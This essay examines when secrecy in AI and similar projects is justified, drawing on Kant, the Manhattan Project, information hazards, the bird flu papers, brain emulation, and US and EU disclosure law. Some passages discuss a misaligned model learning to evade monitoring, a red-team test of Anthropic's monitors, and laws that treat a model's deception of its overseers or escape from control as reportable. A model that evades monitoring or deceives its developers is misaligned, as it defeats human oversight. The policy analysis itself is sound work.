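Someone can have good reasons for keeping a secret but be unwilling to give them. In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defines keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information from reaching them. Lee's *Bok*, a page of extracts from her work, includes her view that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. People need some control over what others know about their plans, for instance, to be able to plan at all. But Kirkus Reviews quotes her as saying that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse". According to the review, she also believed that no single criterion could settle when secrecy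 is right.

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test that an organisation can pass without giving away its secret. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he wrote, if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains why the test should apply to general principles and not to every detail. Police who announce the date of a raid on the mafia will find nobody there, but this does not make the raid unjust, because they can still publicly defend the general rule that police may plan raids in secret. Similarly, a company has to be able to say openly what sort of thing it hides, from whom and why.

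A project may even be able to hide its own existence. American authorities sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a document, because either answer would reveal what they are protecting. According to the encyclopedia, an authority can justify such a refusal if the public has debated the permitted reasons and someone checks how officials use them. An AI company could likewise publish a policy that lets it sometimes use new models for a few months without announcing them. The policy would require the company to tell a named regulator each time and let an outside body review the delay. People would know the rule without knowing which models it currently covers.

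The fairer test of a secrecy policy is whether the people who bear the risk could reasonably accept it once they understood it. It isn't enough for a company to be able to announce the policy and carry on. Kant thought that a ruler with irresistible power could safely publish almost any principle, since nobody could do anything about it, and a company with a large enough lead might be in much the same position.

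The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that an action might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. An AI developer might reason this way if it believed that most people could not understand its project, and it might sometimes be correct. But if it hides both the project and the principle, nobody else can check its reasoning, and it usually stands to make a lot of money.

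Governments have a better claim to secrecy than companies do, because voters and legislatures give them authority. In *State Secrecy and Democracy*, Mokrosinska argues that secrecy can be a legitimate use of democratic authority rather than a suspension of it. The economist Stiglitz starts instead from a basic right to know what the government is doing and a strong presumption of openness. A private company has no mandate from voters to put them at risk. Its ordinary right to trade secrets may cover its training methods, but it is much harder to see how that right could cover concealing a danger to the public.

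### Hiding from violence and hiding from lawful opposition

The people running a project may fear a hostile reaction from two quite different groups: extremists who might attack it, and a much larger number of lawful opponents who might get it regulated or shut down. They can see both as threats to the work, and can easily treat them as one group in a plan for "managing public reaction".

Someone planning an attack has no claim to know where an engineer lives or when a building is empty. A company can say openly that it keeps such facts private, so this reason for secrecy easily passes Kant's publicity test. How much secrecy it justifies depends on how likely an attack is and whether secrecy would prevent it, and the possibility of violence alone does not settle either question.

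Lawful opponents are in a different position from extremists. People use protest and legislation to influence decisions that may affect them, and they cannot use either against a project they have never heard of. If a company hides its work because people would stop it by legal means, it has taken the decision away from them. It would have to defend the principle that a developer may conceal a dangerous project from the public whenever the public would object, which few people outside the company would accept.

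It can be hard to inform citizens without also informing attackers, because an announcement reaches both, but the two groups need different facts. A citizen who wants to oppose a project needs to know that it exists, what it is for and what the risks are. An attacker needs names, addresses and timetables. A company worried about violence can usually publish what the citizen needs and withhold the rest. If disclosing the project's existence would itself be dangerous, the company can still tell a regulator or a committee of legislators in confidence, since they pose no threat of violence. If it won't tell them either, it probably has some other reason for secrecy.

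Projects that might create a mind have a further reason to be careful about secrecy. Kokotajlo expects that a small secret group will have to decide what to do if an AI complains of mistreatment or claims to be sentient. The group may decide that the AI is only playing a part it picked up from science fiction. If the group is wrong, nobody outside can speak up for the AI, including the project's lawful opponents, who could be its only independent advocates.

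### The Manhattan Project and Congress

The Manhattan Project is a hard case because its leaders had about as good a reason for secrecy as anyone could have. The United States was at war with Nazi Germany and did not know how close German scientists were to an atomic bomb. An open debate in Congress would have revealed to Germany that the Americans thought a bomb was possible. A legislator might also have leaked the secret by accident.

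But according to Kokotajlo, the project's leaders also hid it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money. He cites no source for this. If he is right about the motive, they were using secrecy to avoid lawful opposition as well as to keep the work from the enemy. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the project's total cost by 1944 at 0.4 per cent of American GDP, and deciding whether to spend such sums was Congress's job. It would also matter whether the project's leaders told no legislators at all or briefed a few congressional leaders in confidence.

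One defence of the secrecy is that a vote against the bomb could have lost the war, and the project's leaders could not rule that out. This defence depends on what Germany was doing, which the secrecy kept most people from questioning. Germany did not build a bomb, and Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known it would not.

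A few insiders also made a decision that concerned everyone on Earth. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately asked for more time to run calculations and tests. The team found that this was very unlikely and went ahead. Emery-Xu et al. report that Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test. The team was right about the physics, but nobody outside the project could check its calculations or say how small the risk needed to be.

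One can defend one part of this secrecy and reject another. A democracy could openly adopt a rule letting its government hide a weapons programme from the public in wartime, if some elected members know of it and can object. It could hardly adopt a rule letting officials hide a programme from the legislature because they expect legislators to refuse the money. The leaders of an AI company today have a weaker case for secrecy than the Manhattan Project had, because there is no declared war and they have no mandate from the public. Kokotajlo expects that they too will privately fear being shut down, but that fear gives them no right to hide their project from the people who could lawfully shut it down.

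## Deciding what to withhold, and from whom

A developer with a good reason to hide one fact about a project may hide all the related information too, because a single rule is easier to enforce. But a thief could do a great deal with a model's weights and almost nothing with the rules for the staff who use it. A better approach is to list each piece of information and work out who could use it to do harm and who could use it to prevent harm. Those who could prevent harm often need only a summary or a private briefing.

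### Kinds of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the many ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough, as with the nuclear bomb. For an AI developer, the weights are a data hazard, and the news that a certain training method works is an idea hazard that can spread even if the weights are secure.

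An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search countless options for a good one, and experts who all worry publicly about the same weakness help narrow the search. The fact that something is already on the internet is therefore not enough by itself to justify publishing it. But clumsy attempts at suppression also attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

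Bostrom also classifies hazards by the harm they do. Information creates an enemy hazard if it strengthens someone who may want to hurt us, like a burglar who learns when a house will be empty. It creates a competitiveness hazard if it strengthens a rival, who may mean no harm. A knowing-too-much hazard threatens the person who has the information. Two doctors refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's second wife, and a court later sentenced them to death, supposedly for something else. In an AI company, an engineer who can copy the weights without anyone else's approval is a target for bribes and threats. Requiring two people to approve a copy protects both the engineer and the weights.

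Finally, an embarrassment hazard is a risk of distress or a damaged reputation. This is often a poor reason for secrecy, but Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates. After it began to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. A developer could reasonably publish a safety decision and the reasons for it, but keep the minutes of the meeting private so that staff speak freely.

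Bostrom did not try to estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of information, so his categories aren't enough to decide what to withhold. They do make it harder to justify secrecy just by calling information "sensitive", which can mean that a criminal could use it, that a competitor could use it, or that it makes management look careless. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

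### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a discovery can help people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a way to judge which group it helps more.

The first question in deciding what to withhold is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If not, the next question is whether they could use it. Some papers contain everything needed for an attack, while others would still require years of expensive work. Publication most helps attackers who have the skill to apply a discovery but not to make it.

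Defenders may already have the knowledge, or be unable to use it. It also matters how many people would work on a defence, whether a good defence is possible, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws do well on this test. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and computers automatically download the patch, which removes the flaw completely. Attackers may well have found the flaw themselves. Security researchers therefore usually warn the software's maker, allow time for a patch, and then publish.

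The case for publishing is often weaker for research on dangerous viruses than for software. Scientists have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, so instructions for making a virus as hard to vaccinate against would give attackers a weapon and do very little to help defenders. The case for publishing would be stronger if doctors could develop a treatment fairly quickly, so the answer can differ from one virus to the next.

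People who move between fields can bring the wrong habits. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace each building's whole lock system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such flaws was normal in his own field.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were making a similar mistake. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It released them to everyone in steps over the following months, which it called a "staged release". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that the delay was futile. One pointed out that delays in software security often last only about a month.

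But misuse of AI often exploits human habits, which no software update can fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the normally useful habit of recognising people by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to listen to people's calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

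That conclusion is from 2020, and they called their analysis preliminary, but the questions are still useful. Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws in software, where good patches are possible, but defenders benefit only if they find the flaws before attackers do. Giving the model to cybersecurity partners first is sensible because it gives them time to look for flaws before others have the model.

A developer can also release the parts of a research project separately. The scientific idea mostly helps experts who nearly had it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who can't afford the computing power to train a model. The developer could therefore publish the idea and withhold the weights, or publish a tool for defenders before releasing either.

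Shevlane and Dafoe reject a popular excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This stops laboratories from using one another as an excuse, but a single company can't make its rivals follow the rule. If a rival is certain to publish next month, withholding gains only a month, which is worth having if defenders use it. The test also covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of science and the value of knowing what laboratories are doing, so a bad result is a reason against publishing but doesn't settle the question.

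### The bird flu papers

In 2011 an American advisory board tried to divide up the details of a dangerous discovery in this way. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

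On 20 December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The American government was to find a way to give the omitted details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

On 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in late March and changed its mind, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

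After learning more, the board now thought that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and that they were less immediately useful to an attacker than it had feared. Fouchier's revised paper also made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died from it. Six members still disagreed despite the new evidence.

Sharing the methods privately was also hard in practice, because the people who needed them worked in many countries and nobody had a system for choosing recipients, sending them the details quickly and keeping those details secret. By then the idea hazard could no longer be contained, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. An AI developer that plans to give the public a summary and experts the details should arrange how to share the details before it announces the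 summary.

### What to disclose about models in internal use

Charnock and colleagues list in detail what to disclose about models that do important work inside an AI company. They sort the information into four categories and give a benefit, some risks and a remedy for each.

| Category | Benefit of disclosure | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, such as test scores and the share of computing power that internal models use | Outsiders can see how fast AI is advancing inside the company, and in which dangerous areas | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may hurry to catch up | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay; give only rough figures for computing power |
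| Usage, such as the tasks models do and how long they work without human direction | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident might do | Competitors learn about working methods; the company may attract criticism | Publish a general description and give trusted third parties the details |
| Safety mitigations, such as monitoring and the results of attempts to defeat it | Outsiders get evidence that safeguards work, and experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to avoid the safeguards; poor results embarrass the company | Publish summaries or redacted documents and send the rest through secure channels |
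| Governance, such as prohibited uses and who has access | Outsiders can judge whether the company manages its models responsibly | Poor procedures embarrass the company, which may avoid examining itself closely; others may use its weak standards to excuse their own | Publish a summary and let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

Safety information needs the most careful sorting. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without helping anyone attack it. Details of the software that monitors for bad behaviour are more dangerous to release, but an expert may need them to test it. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. The public doesn't need instructions for exploiting those weaknesses, but it has an interest in knowing that someone tested the systems,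 what kinds of weakness he found and whether the company fixed them.

For companies that find the full list too long, Charnock and colleagues pick out four items that they think offer a lot of benefit at little risk:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safety measures are in place
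- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

They count reputational damage among the risks in three of the four categories, which is generous to the companies. A company that reveals that hardly anyone reviews the changes its models make to training code will attract criticism, probably deserved. Confidential review can still be worthwhile, because companies show more to someone who won't embarrass them, but it would be safer with a time limit. The reviewer could keep a weakness private while the company fixes it, then publish at least a summary, as security researchers do with software flaws.

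Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will find such reports hard to check, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written claim can be held against them later. This is optimistic, because a false claim can be used against a company only if somebody finds out the truth. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, who can reveal more than the company chose to publish. California and New York already require developers to tell the authorities something about internal use.

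### Who checks the redactions

A company that redacts a published report is asking readers to trust its reasons. Anthropic said it removed text from its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview if the text would make misuse more likely, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit".

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also describes who would review its redactions. The company had shared the removed text with its internal Stress-Testing Team and with its technical employees more broadly. It said it would also share the text with some external reviewers and ask all reviewers, internal and external, whether the redactions were appropriate. Footnotes in the public version mark some of the redactions and cite protection of intellectual property as the reason.

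This is much better than leaving the company's lawyers to decide alone. A large group of technical staff can notice if a gap hides an embarrassing result instead of a dangerous one. But staff depend on the company for their jobs, and Anthropic promised to ask for comments, not to follow them. Gaps left for commercial reasons need the most outside checking, because the company is weighing its own profits against a benefit to other people. A stronger version would label every gap with the reason for it and let the external reviewers publish a short statement on whether they agreed.

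### Research that might create a conscious system

In the cases so far, disclosure could endanger people outside the project, but if a project might create a conscious system, disclosure could endanger that system too. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) worry that careless or cruel developers could copy such a system, run it in large numbers and make it suffer.

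The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research into AI consciousness, partly for this reason. Butlin and Lappas disagree, arguing that developers might create a conscious system by accident and would need the research to recognise or avoid it. They give the example of Perceiver, an AI design whose developers unintentionally reproduced parts of a "global workspace", which one leading theory connects with consciousness. They don't claim Perceiver was conscious, and they see little reason to think any system in early 2025 was.

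"Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research" proposes five principles. Research should aim mainly to understand consciousness and prevent suffering, and organisations should build conscious systems only if doing so serves those aims and effective safeguards are in place. Work should proceed gradually, with advice from outside experts. Organisations should share what they learn, within limits, and should not make overconfident claims about consciousness in either direction.

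How much to share depends on what readers could do with the information. A team that believes it has built a conscious system should not normally publish the full technical details, since others could then build one and mistreat it. It should protect those details and show them only to vetted experts and authorities. Otherwise it should share as much as it can, because people need access to research before they can use it to protect AI systems.

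More than 100 experts supported the principles in an open letter in February 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and the organisation PRISM has adopted them. Lappas is affiliated with a company, Conscium, as well as with a university. The principles are voluntary, so a project can endorse them and still decide for itself which experts to trust and which information is too dangerous to share.

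### A brain emulation project, item by item

Sandberg (2016), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching an emulated one's. The analogy gives researchers a reason to be careful before anyone knows whether an emulated mouse feels pain.

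Suppose a laboratory has scanned the brain of a person who agreed to this before dying, and is about to run the first emulation. The laboratory could sort its information as follows.

| Item | Regulator | Independent reviewers | Research partners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's existence, aims and funding | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Rules for running, pausing, copying and deleting emulations | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |
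| How many copies are running, and for how long | Everything, immediately | Everything, immediately | Their own experiments | Regular totals |
| Signs of distress, and anything the emulation asks for | Everything, immediately | Everything, immediately | Their own experiments | Summary without private memories |
| Emulation software | On request | Everything | Everything | After a security review |
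| Brain scan and saved states of the emulation | Inspection on site | Inspection on site | Supervised use, no copies | Nothing |
| The donor's identity and memories | Proof of consent | What a welfare check requires | Nothing | Only what the donor agreed to |
| Security measures | Everything | Everything | What they must follow | General description |
| Staff's home addresses and daily movements | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

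The brain scan is the clearest case for secrecy. Few groups could make one, so a leak would give attackers something they could not otherwise get. A thief with suitable software and computers could run it, and nobody could undo the leak or be sure of finding every copy. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's concerns that emulations could lack privacy and that people could copy, edit or erase them. The saved states are just as sensitive, since each contains the emulation's memories up to that moment.

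Deciding whether to publish the software is harder. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open research makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness and free software. Their conclusion is worth reconsidering now that AI models are good at finding security flaws, although defenders can use those models too. Publishing the software is also less risky while scans are rare, because nobody can emulate a particular person without a scan of that person. A project might therefore publish early versions and become more cautious as scanning gets cheaper.

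For an emulated mouse, the rows on consent and private memories would matter much less, but those on copies and distress would stay the same. Whether to publish the site's address depends on the threat to the site, so the answer may differ from one project to another.

### When only outsiders can protect the subject

If the emulation has interests, secrecy can harm it directly, because the people who control it may be the only ones who know it exists. An ordinary research subject can leave, complain to a hospital or tell a relative. An emulated person can do these things only if the project provides a way, and an emulated mouse can't complain at all.

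The project's staff also have a reason not to notice that the system is suffering. Butlin and Lappas say that an organisation that comes to believe it has accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause its work and not deploy the system. This is good advice, but it means that recognising distress could halt the staff's own project. In the table, signs of distress therefore go to the regulator and the reviewers immediately. If the project first had to decide that the distress was real, outsiders might never hear of it.

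The emulation is also one of the audiences. An emulated person would need to know what they are, what the project intends to do with them and how to reach someone outside it. The project might fear that knowing this would cause distress or spoil an experiment. Researchers sometimes withhold facts from human volunteers too, but they normally need approval from an ethics committee. The people who want the experiment should not decide alone what to withhold.

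Confidential reviewers could provide much of the protection without exposing the scan or the person's memories, as long as they can see the records and stop an experiment. If they can only advise, they need permission to speak publicly when the project ignores their advice. The project can agree in advance what they may reveal, such as the number of copies, the kind of treatment and the response to their warning, none of which would help anyone build an emulation.

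Projects will be tempted to say less, because the public may well object. In 2023, 69 per cent of American adults in the Sentience Institute's nationally representative AIMS survey supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good or bad experiences. One in five thought that some existing AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. These answers are three years old and mostly concern a technology respondents had to imagine, so they are a poor guide to how people would react to a particular emulation. But they suggest that some people would want to protect the emulation, while many others would want to prevent such projects altogether.

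The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the debate is also getting worse. In *AI Consciousness* (2025), he describes extreme positions becoming entrenched over the previous year and the two sides mocking each other. Butlin and Lappas fear that a movement for AI rights could provoke a backlash and waste resources on systems that feel nothing. They recommend giving the public better information, including about how uncertain the experts are.

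They warn against dismissing the possibility of consciousness to avoid unwelcome attention, and against making a chatbot insist that it could not be conscious. An emulation project could do something worse by editing the emulation so that it stopped complaining, which would remove the evidence that an outsider most needs. The project should therefore keep the earlier version's complaints and show reviewers a record of every such edit.

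## What the law requires developers to disclose

An AI developer in the United States can lawfully train a powerful model, use it internally for months and never tell the public that it exists. The law requires developers to report mainly model releases, their own assessments of the risk from internal use, and serious incidents. Apart from the release reports, most of this information goes to a government office that keeps it confidential.

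As of December 2026, four sets of rules matter most. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice that tells makers of general-purpose models how to comply. The US federal government has a voluntary scheme, which President Trump ordered in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409.

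### Which companies and incidents the state laws cover

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties in the two state laws apply to large frontier developers.

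Outsiders often can't tell which developers meet the computing threshold, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. By November, press reports on New York's registration scheme also named Anthropic. A regulator who suspects that the law covers a secret project may have to ask the developer for the figure.

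Both laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

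A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

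This list is narrow. If someone stole the weights of even the most dangerous model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt as a result. Deception by the model is the only item on the list that a developer must report before any harm occurs.

### Who must be told, and when

| Trigger | Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
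|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | SB 53, RAISE | Public | At or before release | Yes, with redactions |
| Material change to a large developer's safety framework | SB 53, RAISE | Public | 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| Critical safety incident | SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No, only anonymised annual information |
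| Critical safety incident | RAISE | New York's AI office | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that it happened | No, only anonymised annual information |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | SB 53, RAISE | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery of the danger | No duty to publish |
| Large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No |
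| Large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | RAISE | New York's AI office | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | No |
| Model reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk | EU AI Act | European Commission | Two weeks | The Commission publishes a list of such models |
| Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | EU AI Act | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
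| Planned release of a model with advanced cyber capabilities | Executive Order 14409 | US federal government | Voluntary, with access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No |

### California's SB 53

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

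These release reports don't cover a model that stays inside the company, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deployment either. For internal models, the state relies on the quarterly summaries.

The summaries are a limited tool. A developer has to send a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't require the developer to give notice of each new model or to report test scores. State officials may see the summary only if they need to, and nobody can obtain it under California's public records law. The law expressly allows the state to forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

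Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this rule, fails to file a required report or doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and follow the rule on false statements, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter a great deal if a secret project works for the military.

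The California Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027.

### Whistleblower protection

A regulator can't easily notice that a report is missing, so SB 53 also protects employees who report problems. LawAI describes two levels of protection. Any employee may report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, such as an unreported incident or a misleading statement about safety. "Covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

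The word "covered" might include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. The protection excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended protecting outside evaluators too, but SB 53 doesn't.

A covered employee can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

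For theft of weights, the whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting chapter does, because it includes damage to property. The threshold for catastrophic risk is still high. LawAI points out that an employee who foresaw 49 deaths would not meet it, and worries that people will stay silent because they can't calculate the likely harm. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a small sum for one with $500 million in revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages.

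These provisions don't protect an employee who tells a journalist about a secret model. They also may not protect an employee who tells the attorney general only that the model exists, because keeping it secret is not in itself a violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It copies much of SB 53 but shortens the time for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that warns the police within 24 hours about an imminent danger must still send the 72-hour report, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

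New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must list the address of each of their New York offices and, if they are privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the company. The state can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to register. A large developer therefore has to tell the state that it is working there, even if it can keep a particular model secret.

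New York's registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal and will also accept reports of suspected incidents from the public. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries on internal use, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DIGIT can also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies.

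The legislature dropped some protections from the RAISE Act. The final version has no whistleblower chapter and does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The missing chapter may matter less than it would in California, because New York's general whistleblower law is broader and can apply to a danger to a single person. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

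### The European Union

The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act.

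The code also covers risks from internal use. Delaney and colleagues interpret the code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as requiring companies to plan how they will manage those risks and to report on their safeguards and the remaining danger. They propose that a company write one report to satisfy all three whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would share information about possible insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

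The Act mainly regulates companies that place models on the European market. A model that an American company uses only in its own research may well fall outside it.

### The gap for models that are never announced

Executive Order 14409 has a similar limit. It tells federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

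If a developer doesn't plan to release a model, the 30-day period never begins. *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The paper comes from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that generally praises the administration's AI policy. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, but it doesn't say whether officials could then test the model, or at what stage.

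The institute finds the same gap in the government's compulsory powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users in response. The department allowed access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. A reportedly leaked copy of the order named only those two models, so foreign employees could apparently still have used a stronger successor. Some reports suggested that such a model had finished training in late June.

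The institute proposes three remedies. Officials could interpret the voluntary scheme as covering undisclosed models, the president could require companies to hand those models over, or companies could report regularly on their best internal systems. In each case, the duty would begin as soon as a system matched or beat the company's best existing model on the classified tests.

The gap is real, but the institute exaggerates when it calls undisclosed models "entirely unknown" to the government. Anthropic showed Mythos Preview to government testers before announcing it, though no law required this. The proposed trigger would also be awkward to apply. A training run produces many snapshots, each perhaps slightly better than the last, and sending them all to several agencies would give thieves more places to steal them from. Regular reports avoid this problem and are the best of the three options.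 They could resemble the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues recommend, with a confidential version for the government.

State law also has a gap, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to file quarterly summaries. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that plans no product before superintelligence, probably has far less, so it would not have to send one to California or New York even if it trained a model above the computing threshold. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not have to publish a transparency report unless it released the model. A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small businesses, but it works badly for a well-funded laboratory that has decided not to sell anything.

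### The White House's unpublished framework

*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that technology companies and policy groups were already complaining in July about the government's lack of openness on model testing. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to present the voluntary framework the order had called for. The companies agreed to the framework, but the administration said it did not plan to publish it.

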